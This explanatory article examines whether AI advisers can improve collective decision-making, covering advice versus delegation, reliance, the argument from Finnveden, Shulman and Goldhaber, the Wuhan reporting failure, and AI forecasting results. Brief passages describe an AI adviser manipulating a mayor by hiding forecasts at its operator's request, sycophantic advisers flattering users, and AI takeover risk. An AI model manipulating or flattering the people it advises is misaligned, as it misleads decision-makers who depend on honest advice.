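# Can AI advice improve human collective decision-making, and why good advice often goes unfollowed

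## What advice is, and the stages between advice and a better decision

An AI adviser is an artificial intelligence system that recommends a judgement or an action and leaves the decision to a person or a group. Some AI advisers do a single job, such as predicting whether a loan applicant will repay or checking a scan for a tumour. Others are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and answer in ordinary language. People ask them about almost anything, from whether to sell a house to how to word a treaty clause. Research on AI advice draws on older research into how people use advice from other people, and on older work in political science about why governments disregard their own experts.

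Some of the current interest in AI advice comes from people who worry about catastrophes and hope that AI advisers will help governments, companies and the public avoid large mistakes. Qureshi, in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, sorts the relevant tools into two groups. Epistemic tools, such as fact-checkers and forecasting systems, help people understand what is true and what is likely to happen. Coordination tools help groups with competing interests reach agreements and keep them. An AI adviser is mostly an epistemic tool, and its supporters hope for epistemic enhancement, a general improvement in how well people or institutions find out what is true and foresee consequences, whatever their goals. Epistemic enhancement does not necessarily improve coordination. For example, two countries may continue an arms race even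 though both foresee that it will ruin them.

### Advice, information, persuasion and delegation

Suppose heavy rain is falling upstream of a river town, and the mayor has until midnight to decide whether to evacuate the low-lying districts. The emergency office is running an AI system that has access to the river gauges and the street map.

If the system reports a 30% chance that the river will top the levee before dawn, it has given the mayor information relevant to the decision, but the mayor still has to work out what to do. It gives advice when it recommends evacuating the low districts, starting at ten o'clock. *Advice from artificial intelligence* (2024), a review by psychologists at two American universities, defines advice as communication about the future that concerns the decision-maker's action, is intended, or appears intended, to guide that action, and arises where a decision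 or problem makes action relevant. The adviser doesn't have to know more than the person being advised.

Researchers disagree about what counts as advice. Dalal and Bonaccio (2010), in *What types of advice do decision-makers prefer?*, noted that decision research had typically used the word only for a recommendation of which option to choose. They also counted recommendations against an option, information about the options, and suggestions about how to decide. The philosopher Habgood-Coote (2024), in *Thinking Together*, separates advising someone *to* do something from advising someone *that* something is the case. On this view, a friend who mentions that there are frogs on the cycle path has advised the cyclist, even if the cyclist hears no recommendation. The bare flood forecast would be advice too. The narrower usage suits AI advisers better, because a mayor can follow or reject a recommendation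 but not a river level.

Advice also differs from an order. Habgood-Coote argues that a person who receives advice keeps both the problem and the responsibility for resolving it. He distinguishes the two by what happens when someone objects. A teenager ordered to be home by half past ten can only ask the parent to relent. If the parent merely advises against a third beer, the teenager can ask what would be so bad about it, and a parent who loses that argument has to withdraw the advice. The mayor can likewise ask the system why the evacuation should start at ten, and the strength of the recommendation depends on the answer.

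Persuasion differs from advice in its aim. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines it as any influence directed at changing a person's belief or behaviour, with no reference to truth. Suppose the system's operator has told it to get the town evacuated whatever the gauges show. It shows the mayor photographs of flooded streets and leaves out every forecast in which the river stays within its banks. This is persuasion, even if the levee does break at three in the morning. Akbulut and colleagues would class it as manipulation, which bypasses a person's capacity to reason. Rational persuasion instead uses relevant facts and sound reasons, and leaves room for reflection.

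Advice and rational persuasion overlap, since an adviser who thinks the mayor is underestimating the danger may argue the point forcefully. *Philosophical Advice*, an essay on philosophers who make practical recommendations, goes further and treats securing acceptance as the defining aim of advice. That makes advice too hard to distinguish from persuasion, because a system that won the mayor over with frightening photographs would count as a successful adviser, which seems wrong.

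In delegation, the mayor hands over the decision itself, and the system sounds the sirens and closes the roads. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes delegation as transferring authority, responsibility and accountability along with the task. In an intermediate arrangement, the system acts unless a person overrides it. This is further from advice than it looks. If the sirens are set to sound at ten unless the mayor cancels them, the town will be evacuated even if the mayor is on the phone or still undecided at that time.

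Advice can become delegation even when the mayor signs every order, so a human signature is weak evidence that an arrangement is only advisory. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI in organisations, applies a distinction between formal and real authority that the economists Aghion and Tirole drew in 1997. Formal authority is the official right to decide, while real authority goes to whoever controls information and initiative. Suppose the system offers the mayor two options, to evacuate everyone now or to wait for the next forecast. If the mayor never hears about the option of moving only the care home and the riverside streets, the system has made a large part of the decision. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) similarly points out that AI drafting suggestions can influence what people write and the opinions they express, even when they keep final approval.

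### What makes a decision collective

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes collective decision procedures as ways of combining individual inputs, such as votes or judgements, into one collective output. Majority rule is a familiar example. If a town council votes on raising the levee, each vote in favour can be counted as +1 and each vote against as −1. The council raises the levee if the sum is positive and does not if it is negative. A sum of zero is a tie.

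The evacuation order does not fit this picture because one person makes it, yet it binds the whole town. Sartori (1975), in *Will Democracy Kill Democracy?*, used the term "collectivized" for decisions that apply to a whole collectivity and are enforced on it, whether one person, a few or many make them. If the mayor issues no order, the outcome for the town is the combined result of what thousands of households separately choose to do that night. A collective decision, in the sense that matters for AI advice, is therefore a choice made by or binding on a group, through voting, negotiation, an institution's procedure or the combined effect of separate choices.

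Because of this breadth, the right recipient of the advice varies. Excellent advice to the mayor may never reach a household. Advice that is right for each household on its own may jam the only bridge if they all follow it at the same hour.

### Why a good decision can have a bad outcome

Suppose the mayor evacuates on the 30% forecast and the river doesn't flood. Shops lose a day's trade, and a care-home patient dies in the ambulance. Whether the mayor made a mistake depends on what was at stake when the decision was made. Suppose evacuating does 1 unit of harm, a flood that catches people in their beds does 20, and evacuating prevents all of the flood's harm. Staying then has an expected harm of 0.3 × 20 = 6, compared with 1 for leaving. On these figures the mayor should evacuate whenever the chance of flooding is above 5%, even though about 19 in 20 evacuations ordered close to that threshold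 will turn out to have been unnecessary.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, quote the decision theorist Edwards: "A decision is therefore a bet". Information that emerges only after a decision has no direct bearing on how good the decision was. But they allow that outcomes can be indirect evidence. Someone who cannot find out what the mayor knew may reasonably treat a disaster as a sign of poor judgement. A run of similar cases can also show that forecasts are too low, as when floods follow 60% of the forecasts that gave a 30% chance. Baron and Hershey also note that people do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well, so a reckless decision that happens to succeed tends to escape scrutiny.

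Some questions have a ground truth, a known correct answer that someone can check the advice against, such as whether a tumour is malignant. When an adviser predicts a flood and recommends evacuating, the river level at dawn is the ground truth for the prediction, but it does not settle whether the recommendation was correct. The recommendation was correct if it was the best bet on the evidence available that evening. Wars and pandemics call for advice of this kind, but they happen too rarely for an adviser to build up a long record that others can learn from.

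### From correct advice to a good result

Advice improves outcomes only if it is correct, somebody with the power to act consults it, understands it, believes it and acts on it, and the action serves a good end. Any of these steps can fail. When a city may need an evacuation, for example, the system may name the wrong district. The mayor may never open the forecast, may read "30%" as "it won't happen", or may believe the forecast but have no buses to move people.

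Emergency planners judge warnings by the later stages as well as by accuracy. *Factors That Affect Response*, training material from the US disaster agency FEMA, counts a warning as successful when people take it seriously and respond in a timely and effective way. Timing matters because there is almost always a delay between receiving an alert and taking protective action, as the National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) notes. A household that believes the warning at eleven may set off at one, after the bridge has closed. Whether the goal is good is a separate matter, because sound advice is goal-neutral, meaning useful for any aim. It would serve a mayor who wanted the riverside cleared for a developer equally well.

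Uptake is the degree to which advice, once received, changes what people decide and do. If the mayor had already decided to evacuate before seeing the advice, the town's action would match the advice but would not be caused by it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that an observer cannot infer reliance when a person's first decision already agrees with the AI's advice. Researchers therefore often ask people for a first judgement, show them the advice and ask again. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists two common measures. One is the fraction of answers that people switch to match the advice. The other, for answers on a scale, is the weight of advice, which is how far people move from their first estimate towards the advice, as a fraction of the full distance.

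Some invented numbers show how the stages combine. The chances below are illustrative, and each one assumes that the stages before it have succeeded.

| Stage | In the flood | Illustrative chance | Correct advice acted on if this stage alone became certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The system recommends the right evacuation | 0.9 | 15% |
| Consulted | The mayor looks at the recommendation in time | 0.6 | 22.5% |
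| Understood and believed | The mayor grasps it and accepts it | 0.5 | 27% |
| Acted on | The mayor gives the order | 0.5 | 27% |

Multiplying the four chances gives 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.135, so an adviser that is right nine times in ten produces correct advice that somebody acts on in only 13.5% of cases. Making the advice perfect would raise the figure to 15%. Raising the chance of action from 0.5 to 0.75 without changing the adviser would raise it to about 20%. In general, improving a stage from *p* to *q* multiplies the result by *q*/*p*, so the stage with the lowest chance has the most room for gain. If the adviser were right only three times in ten, that stage would be the advice itself, and making it perfect would more than triple the result.

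The chance that the town does the right thing may be higher than 13.5%, because the mayor may evacuate without any help. The stages may also depend on one another. People might consult and believe an adviser more often if it had a perfect record. If a perfect record also raised the chance of consultation to 0.8 and of belief to 0.7, the result would be 28% instead of 15%.

Dependence between the stages can also make advice less effective. Advice is most useful when it contradicts what the mayor already thinks, but that may well be when the mayor is least inclined to believe it. Suppose that half of the advice confirms the mayor's view and has a 0.9 chance of being believed, while the other half contradicts it and has a 0.1 chance. The average chance is still 0.5 and the overall figure is still 13.5%, but the figure is 2.7% for the contradicting half, which is the only half that could change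 the decision.

### Under-reliance and over-reliance

Wrong advice passes through the same stages. In the example, the system is wrong one time in ten, and a mayor who cannot tell its errors from its successes will act on wrong advice 1.5% of the time. Raising the chance of action to 0.75 increases that to 2.25%. This is worthwhile with such an accurate adviser, unless the errors do far more harm than the successes do good. If the adviser were right only half the time, acting on its advice more often would add as many errors as successes.

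*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, describes two opposite failures. Under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, as when the system rightly recommends evacuation and the mayor doesn't order one. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, as when a mayor cancels a planned evacuation because the system mistakenly reports no danger. Appropriate reliance is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Raees and Papangelis also distinguish reliance, which is behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude, so a mayor may distrust the system and still have to rely on it.

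Urging people to trust AI more mostly replaces under-reliance with over-reliance, and urging them to trust it less does the opposite. A mayor who always follows the system's advice never under-relies, but accepts every error. Raees and Papangelis regard this as mere compliance, even when the system is accurate enough to produce good results. Compliance can still be hard to beat. If the system is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no decisions and the mayor alone would be right on 70, always following the system gives 90 right answers. If the mayor instead tries to pick out the system's mistakes, catches five of the ten and wrongly overrules eight sound recommendations, the result is 87 right answers.

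## The case that AI advisers would prevent large mistakes

The hope that AI advisers will avert catastrophes depends on a view of where catastrophes come from. Most of the people who hold this view work on the risks of advanced AI, and they think humanity is more likely to blunder into disaster than to choose it. Their argument has four premises:

1. Many disasters are errors that almost nobody wanted.
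2. These errors happen largely because people misunderstand their situation or fail to coordinate.
3. AI can reduce both misunderstanding and failures of coordination.
4. Starting early matters, because the tools have to be in use before the most dangerous decisions arrive.

If all four are true, people who want to prevent catastrophes have good reason to build AI advisers now and give them to decision-makers.

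### Errors that almost nobody wanted

Lukas Finnveden discusses the risk of AI systems seizing control from humans in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay on the website of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He thinks most of this risk comes from "unforced errors", or avoidable mistakes. In his view, the vast majority of powerful people don't want an AI takeover, but many of them underestimate the danger. His estimate of the probability of takeover would fall by more than half if he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it. He makes a similar claim about human extinction, adding that the many people who don't want it could probably stop the few who do.

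The halving is one person's judgement, and it is for a world where people hold accurate beliefs, which requires more than access to an accurate adviser. Suppose the starting estimate is 20% and accurate beliefs would halve it to 10%. If advisers had only a one-in-four chance of producing those beliefs, the estimate would fall to 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 20% = 17.5%. Some risk also remains when everyone is well informed, and Finnveden worries about races between states that see as much difference between winning and losing as between losing and a takeover.

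Raymond Douglas makes a more ambitious version of the claim in *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory*, a post on an online forum. Since almost nobody wants the world to end, he argues, people would end it only because they were not good enough at understanding their situation, steering their institutions and acting together. He infers that above some possibly high threshold of societal competence, civilisation could largely stop endangering itself. One commenter objected that improving these abilities is an endless task. Douglas agreed, and described the feasible goal as a tipping point beyond which society can keep solving new problems. This is easier to believe than a permanent escape from danger but harder to test, because a society that had survived so far could not easily tell whether it had passed the tipping point or had just been lucky.

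Douglas also names an exception to the first premise. Some people would accept a substantial risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims differ from what its makers intended, if AI brought medical advances soon enough to save them or their families. They would knowingly risk a catastrophe they don't want, so an adviser that told them the odds might not change their minds.

Qureshi supports the first two premises with history. Institutions ignored climate scientists for decades, responded badly to early warnings about COVID-19, and rushed into wars that all sides later regretted. Qureshi argues that people sometimes misunderstand the facts or fail to see a problem coming, and at other times know about it but do too little or cannot coordinate. Doing too little about a known problem fits awkwardly into the second premise, and the climate example is at least partly a case of this, since institutions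 did not act on the scientists' correct advice. If many large mistakes are like this one, a more accurate adviser would improve the advice, which was already good, rather than how institutions use it.

### What AI could add

AI advisers might still help by making good analysis much cheaper. Finnveden points out that people can copy software for free, so they could hand far more investigation and forecasting to AI systems than to human experts. Researchers can also control exactly what information an AI system has seen, so they can run repeatable experiments on which ways of reasoning lead to true conclusions. Qureshi's coordination tools would address the other half of the second premise. A negotiation tool could simulate thousands of hours of bargaining in search of a deal that suits everyone, and a verification system could monitor whether the parties keep to it.

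Ben Goldhaber's *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History* applies the argument to AI itself. Once AI systems can design and build more capable ones, each generation would help make the next, and progress might speed up sharply in what is known as an intelligence explosion. Goldhaber argues that trusted advisers would warn against an uncontrolled intelligence explosion if it really were dangerous, and that humanity could coordinate around the warning. For this to work, people must turn to the advisers and trust them, the advisers must deserve that trust by using reliable methods, and there must be enough common ground for different people and systems to trust one another's reasoning. He opposes building advisers to promote a particular policy, because deciding the answer in advance would destroy the trust that makes them useful.

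Goldhaber describes two ways AI advisers could prevent large mistakes. In the first, everyone has a trustworthy adviser, most people learn that they stand to lose from an uncontrolled explosion, and each person realises that everyone else has learned the same thing. A supermajority then opposes the race openly. In the second, advisers show governments what game they are playing and how their rivals see it, and the governments find a stable agreement.

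Whether the second scenario works depends on the game. Suppose two countries can each race to build more powerful AI or hold back. Each country gets 4 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Holding back is the better choice for a country that thinks the other is more likely than not to hold back too. In this game, advice that both countries trust could be enough, because it gives each one reason to expect the other to hold back.

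Now suppose that a country racing alone gets 5 points instead of 3. Racing is then better by one point whatever the other country does, so an honest adviser serving only one country's interests would recommend it, even though both countries end up with 1 point instead of 4. To get 4 each, they would need an enforceable agreement. Advice might still help by changing how the countries value the outcomes. If an adviser convinced both governments that the winner might lose control of its own AI, they might value racing alone at 3 instead of 5. Some apparent conflicts of interest therefore rest partly on factual mistakes, and Finnveden's claim is most plausible for those.

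### The pandemic with trusted advisers

Carl Shulman, who studies the long-run effects of AI, has given the most detailed illustration of the argument. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he imagined the COVID-19 pandemic in a world with credible, highly capable AI advisers. Some steps in his scenario supply knowledge that people lacked, while others change the incentives of people who may already have known what to do.

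Shulman begins with prevention. He estimates that COVID-19 did more than $10 trillion in damage and thinks it would have been worth spending $100 billion a year to prevent such a pandemic. That spending would be justified if it removed a yearly risk of at least 1%, since 1% of $10 trillion is $100 billion. Experts already knew that pandemics recur and that coronaviruses were a likely source, so AI advisers would need to convince the politicians who control budgets. This would work if politicians fail to fund prevention because they don't understand its value.

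In Wuhan, where the first patients appeared, the main problem was incentives. Local officials may have kept the news from their superiors because a panic could hurt their careers. In Shulman's version, an adviser recommends what is reasonable given the whole country's objectives. An official who raises the alarm can then point to the advice if superiors complain, so it helps even officials who already knew that raising the alarm was right.

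National leaders in Beijing did not know what was happening. Their AI systems would have read newspapers and conflicting local reports, worked out the situation, and forecast how likely the outbreak was to escape, cost trillions of dollars and damage the ruling party. That forecast would have given the leaders strong reasons of their own to act. The episode summary *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI* suggests that advisers could have recommended stopping travel out of Wuhan in November or December 2019, and that this might have contained the virus, as SARS was contained in 2003.

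If the virus had spread anyway, the next failure to prevent would have been testing in the United States. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) botched and delayed its own test while preventing others from testing. Shulman's AI advisers would show the president how the growing epidemic threatened his re-election and recommend overruling the agency. The advice would correct his ignorance, since he already wants to win but doesn't see how testing affects his chances.

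Vaccine development involved both problems. Operation Warp Speed was a US programme that paid for mass production of vaccines before trials had shown whether they worked. Shulman thinks it would have been worth spending at least ten times as much on it. An adviser could explain the economics to politicians who didn't understand them. But some politicians feared the embarrassment of paying for a vaccine that failed, and expected less blame for a slow rollout. Public advice would have to change their incentives by protecting those who followed it from blame and, Shulman expects, by making those who ignored it look worse.

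An adviser could also have pointed out what was holding up challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. One of Shulman's examples is a commission that goes home for the weekend when it could have decided three days earlier. Pointing this out would not by itself hurry the commission, but it would inform leaders, who could then replace people or cancel rules.

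The last step is purchasing. Shulman estimates that European governments that haggled over vaccine prices lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved. If finance ministries didn't realise this, seeing the calculation might have been enough to change the decision. If they knew but were answerable only for their own budgets, they needed different incentives.

### What happened in Wuhan

The Wuhan step is the best one to check against history, because China had already tried to solve that problem with better information. After the 2003 SARS crisis, it expanded its disease-reporting system and built automated alerts (Dali Yang, 2026). Lv, Luo and Duckett, in *Centralization vs. Decentralization in COVID-19 Responses*, found that China sought to centralise early reporting to overcome problems that SARS had revealed. Yang Gonghuan, a former deputy director of China's CDC, told the South China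 Morning Post that the system cost 730 million yuan and had worked well for avian flu and plague, though on a much smaller scale.

Hospitals could use this system to notify Beijing instantly. In December 2019 they instead deferred to local health officials, who withheld information about cases because they did not want to share bad news, according to *The New York Times*. Yang Gonghuan said she had learned that nobody used the system at any point that month.

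Beijing's ignorance affected its response. Swaine concludes that the top leadership moved quickly, and at times ruthlessly, once it recognised how serious the outbreak was, which supports Shulman's claim that well-informed leaders would have acted. But the leaders were ignorant partly because people below them had reasons not to report, so the second premise is misleading if it means that misunderstanding is the root cause. An AI adviser in Beijing that relied on the official reporting system would have missed the same cases.

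Poor judgement played a part too. Swaine notes that expert teams sent by the central government also failed to detect how serious the outbreak was. Good Authority, a site where political scientists write about current events, describes a local investigation that concluded on 30 December that there were no clusters of cases, although several members of one family had become infected. Three weeks passed before a new national team concluded that the virus was highly contagious. A good AI adviser might have reached that conclusion much sooner from the family's infections, if someone had shown it the report.

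Shulman's advisers would have two advantages over the reporting system. They would draw on many sources, including newspapers, so officials would find it harder to withhold information from them, and they would give local officials an excuse for raising the alarm. The history casts some doubt on how much this excuse would help, because reporting was already supposed to be automatic. An official who let it proceed could have pointed to the rules, and evidently that wasn't enough protection. An AI recommendation would protect officials better only if their superiors honoured it when the news was bad.

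### Power and the wish to know

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman, objected that politics is about power as well as understanding. An opposition party could ask its own AI advisers how to delay the vaccine until after the election. In Shulman's example, advice about winning re-election produces good policy only because a fast vaccine happens to help the president. Advice can serve any goal, and a rival with different interests would get equally competent help.

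Shulman replies that sabotage works mainly because voters blame the wrong people. If voters could ask a reliable adviser which party would leave them better off, or whether a bad year was due to a natural disaster or to the government's response, politicians would have more reason to govern well. He thinks 5% of voters switching sides based on such answers might be enough. That is plausible in a close election, where two parties have 47.5% each and the remaining 5% decide the winner by following the advice, but those voters could not change the result if one party led 55% to 40%.

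The reply assumes that at least some voters want accurate answers. A commenter on the Forethought essay *The good, the bad and the ugly: AI impacts on epistemics* argued that motivation may be most of the problem. The commenter treats good collective understanding as roughly the product of how hard people try to understand and their ability to do so. AI tools mostly raise ability. When people feel threatened, or when the truth is hard to make out, they may fall back on "tribal cognition", saying and believing things that maintain their alliances. If only one person in ten is trying to find the truth, even perfect tools will directly help only a tenth of people.

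Shulman regards the evidence on this as mixed. There is very little demand for a news service that openly promises to lie, and even the Soviet party newspaper was named *Pravda* ("truth"). But when people can choose their media, they tend to prefer outlets that confirm their prejudices. Shulman expects some people to ask AI to help them keep their faith or their politics, and to find a respectable-sounding reason for it. His best guess is still that AI will greatly improve public understanding, though he says the overall effect could be much better or much worse.

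Finnveden answers that people often choose the truth when the choice is clear enough. When a question is unclear, someone can believe what suits them and still think of themselves as honest, and better tools would make this harder. He adds that people may adopt a new method more willingly before they know what it will conclude, since most expect it to support what they already believe. That is a reason to introduce AI advisers before the most divisive questions come up. Early adoption doesn't show that people will keep using an adviser once it contradicts them, and Finnveden expects opposition from people who learn in advance that a method will go against their views.

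### The comparison with the internet

A commenter on Douglas's post wrote that in 1980 they would have expected the internet to do far more for coordination and sensible decisions than 2025-era LLMs. In practice the internet "was not great at this", and the commenter expects LLMs likewise to make things both better and worse.

Research on digital media suggests that the internet's effects have been mixed. In *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media*, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues examined 496 articles on digital media and politics. They found that digital media use was linked to people participating more in politics and consuming more information, but also to lower political trust, more populism and more polarisation. The University of Bristol, announcing the review, noted that such developments can benefit emerging democracies and destabilise established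 ones. Some of this evidence is only correlational, and none of these outcomes directly measures whether governments make fewer large mistakes. Still, easier access to information did not lead people to agree generally on the facts.

Another commenter blamed the way companies ran the internet, saying that online communities had been fairly cooperative until firms such as Facebook began to measure engagement and found that anger increased it. AI advisers could go wrong in the same way if companies train them to keep users coming back. Goldhaber's first scenario assumes that developers have largely solved sycophancy, an adviser's tendency to flatter users and favour what they already think.

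Douglas accepts that LLMs will by default have both good and bad effects, but he sees several differences from the internet. The dangers of AI are pressing, so people may be more motivated to coordinate. He thinks the average head of a leading AI company worries about causing extinction, while the average head of a social media company may be content with a product that is bad for the world overall. Few people control AI, which may make it easier to steer. Much of the benefit would also come from helping a small number of powerful decision-makers, which does not require improving public debate as a whole.

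That last difference is the most persuasive, because a head of government can benefit from a trusted adviser without millions of people changing how they read the news. But it supports only part of the argument, since Shulman's informed voters and Goldhaber's supermajority both require the broad public improvement that the internet failed to deliver. The concentration of control has a drawback too, because the few companies that could steer AI advice towards the truth could also steer it towards their own interests.

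### Why start early, and whether to start at all

The fourth premise is that speeding up a tool by a few months could matter a great deal if it changed the order in which capabilities arrive, as Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues. Suppose a dangerous AI capability will arrive in 12 months and the tool for managing it in 14. Bringing the tool forward by three months would put it in place a month before the danger.

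Early work could also have lasting effects. People with good tools for reasoning find it easier to recognise and adopt better ones, while people with poor tools may not be able to tell which methods deserve trust. *The good, the bad and the ugly* concludes that small early differences could grow as a result. This is a reason for care as well as speed, because people may come to trust a flawed adviser that arrives first and keep trusting it after a better one appears. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* adds that once AI automates much of the research, people's willingness to adopt and trust the tools is likely to become a key bottleneck.

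One objection is that companies will build these tools anyway, since AI firms already compete to make systems that reason well and businesses will pay for good forecasts. Qureshi agrees that this reduces the value of separate efforts, but argues that the market leaves gaps. Traders will pay for price predictions, for example, but few customers will pay for tools that help with ethical questions. Inventions can also take a long time to be used. Qureshi's example is the mRNA technology behind some COVID-19 vaccines, which researchers had proven in the mid-2000s but which produced those vaccines only in late 2020. *AI Tools for Existential Security* estimates that deliberate effort might bring forward the most profitable applications by only weeks or months, but neglected ones by many months or even years.

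Finnveden takes this objection into account when recommending projects. He advises against those that industry has huge incentives to pursue, such as making AI agents that can work on longer tasks. He prefers work such as having AI generate and resolve large numbers of forecasting questions, which could be used to test and train forecasters. He also favours experiments on which kinds of argument lead people towards the truth.

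The opposite worry is that building these tools will speed up dangerous AI, because a system that forecasts well may also plan well, and successful products attract investment to the whole field. Qureshi replies that any such effect would be tiny beside the billions of dollars that companies already spend on general AI, and that very few projects were working on decision-making tools in 2025. Extra work on these tools could therefore advance them a lot while adding little to general AI. A hundred extra people would double a field of a hundred but enlarge a field of 100,000 by only 0.1%.

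Qureshi also recommends choosing safer tools, such as fact-checkers, over those that rely on strategic planning or persuasion. This advice is harder to reconcile with the rest of the case. Shulman's advisers forecast how an epidemic will develop and tell a president how to get round a reluctant agency, which is strategic planning. Goldhaber's advisers explain the likely consequences of moves in an arms race. A fact-checker could do little of this, so the tools that would do most to prevent large mistakes seem to be among those most likely to add to dangerous capabilities.

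Speeding up work on such a tool may not help if the same work also speeds up the danger. In the timing example, the danger is due in 12 months and the tool in 14, so bringing the tool forward by three months gives it a one-month lead. But if that work also brings the danger forward by two months, the danger arrives in month 10 and the tool in month 11, too late to help when the danger arrives. Qureshi thinks some acceleration could still be worthwhile if the tools made people much better at handling the world's largest problems, but recommends the work only for people well suited to it and suggests that a few hundred would be enough for now. *AI Tools for Existential Security* is more confident, and proposes that around 30% of the people working to reduce existential risks should focus on AI applications of this kind.

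## How good AI advice is on the questions that matter

The case for AI advisers requires their advice to be right on the questions where people make large mistakes. Researchers have mostly tested AI on other questions, whose answers are soon known and undisputed. The river town faces both kinds of question.

| Kind of question | Example | When an answer arrives | How clear the answer is |
|---|---|---|---|
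| Short-term forecast | Will the river top the levee this month? | Within weeks | Very clear, because gauges record it |
| Diagnosis | What is making residents ill after the flood? | Days to months | Usually clear, though the final diagnosis can be wrong |
| Policy effect | Would a higher levee save lives over 20 years? | Years | Unclear, because nobody sees the same town without the levee |
| Strategy | Should the town sue the city upstream or bargain with it? | Years, if ever | Very unclear, because the choice happens once and changes what others do |
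| Ethics | How much should residents pay to protect people born in 2100? | Never | No observation would settle it |

These differences affect both how well developers can train an AI system and how well anyone can judge it. Forethought attributes part of the success of AI coding agents to how easy it is to check whether code works. Forecasting has a similar advantage. A developer can give the system a question from last year with only the information available at the time, score its answer, change its instructions and run it again, which isn't possible with people who already know the outcome.

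There is no such score for strategy or ethics, so developers have to rely on people, or on other AI systems, to judge which answers are better. Forethought points out that people are poor judges of whether a piece of conceptual reasoning clarifies a problem or merely feels satisfying. Training on their ratings could therefore make a system more persuasive without making it more accurate. General reasoning ability probably carries over partly to these questions, and Forethought expects most tools to become fairly useful that way, but it is harder to make them excellent or to know whether they are.

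### How to score a forecast

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as it predicts. When it gives a 30% chance of a flood, for example, a flood should follow about 30% of the time. But calibration isn't enough to make forecasts useful. Suppose the river floods on three of ten stormy nights. A system that gives a 30% chance every night is perfectly calibrated, but the mayor can't learn from its forecasts which nights are dangerous.

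The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, takes account of this. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. The first system scores (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.21. Suppose a second system gives 60% on five of the nights, including the three with floods, and 0% on the rest. It is also perfectly calibrated and scores (3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.12. If the mayor evacuates the town whenever the chance is above 5%, the first system leads to ten evacuations and the second to five, including all three flood nights in both cases.

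A third system that picked out the same five nights but gave 90% instead of 60% would score 0.165. It is overconfident, and a long enough record would show that the event happens on only about 60% of the nights when it says 90%. Forecasters also get their lowest expected Brier score by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% and reports *q* expects a score of 0.3(1 − *q*)² + 0.7*q*², which is lowest when *q* is 0.3. Developers can therefore train a system to minimise the score without teaching it to exaggerate.

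### Forecasts that resolve within months

AI systems now forecast about as well as very good human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest, run by the website Metaculus, that both people and machines can enter. In the cup that ended in September 2026, an AI won for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions included whether any US state or EU country would restrict data-centre development and how much Brent crude oil would cost. The winning system's developer spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

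A cup has only about fifty questions, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* warns that luck plays a large part in every such contest. The human entrants are also not necessarily the world's best. Metaculus runs a stricter comparison between professional forecasters and bots (automated AI forecasters). In the spring 2026 round, it hid the professionals' forecasts so the bots could not copy them. It chose the ten best bots by their results on a separate set of questions, then combined each side's forecasts into a team forecast, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

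Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported that the team of ten professionals beat the team of ten bots by 0.26 points per question that summer, down from 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025. On the logarithmic score Metaculus uses for this comparison, a 20-point gap on a yes-or-no question is roughly the difference between giving the actual outcome a 61% chance and giving it 50%, while a 0.26-point gap is the difference between 50.1% and 50%. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 94% of the time, so the result is a statistical tie.

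The bots have clearly closed most of the gap, but a tie of this kind doesn't prove that the teams are equal. In the spring, the professionals led by 1.25 points, with a margin of error that ran from a professional lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

Part of the explanation is how much research an AI system can do. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen estimates that a language model can do a week of human research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. The forecaster also says AI systems sometimes misapply probability, are too confident in their reasoning, or miss connections that other forecasters would make.

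Another explanation is that AI forecasters may borrow from market prices. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with people with outstanding forecasting records, but it last collected those people's forecasts in 2024 and extrapolates from them. A critique, *The copier line*, found that none of 527 forecasters on this benchmark had demonstrably beaten the market price they were shown. Good Judgment, a firm that sells human forecasts, argues in *Not So Fast* that an AI anchored to markets will move whenever they move. A government considering sanctions may have no market price to start from, so parity on questions with a price may not carry over to its decision.

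These results support using AI for the short-term factual questions within a larger policy decision, such as whether a parliament will ratify a treaty by March. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from leading human forecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At that price, an official could request a hundred forecasts before a meeting.

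### From forecasting events to comparing policies

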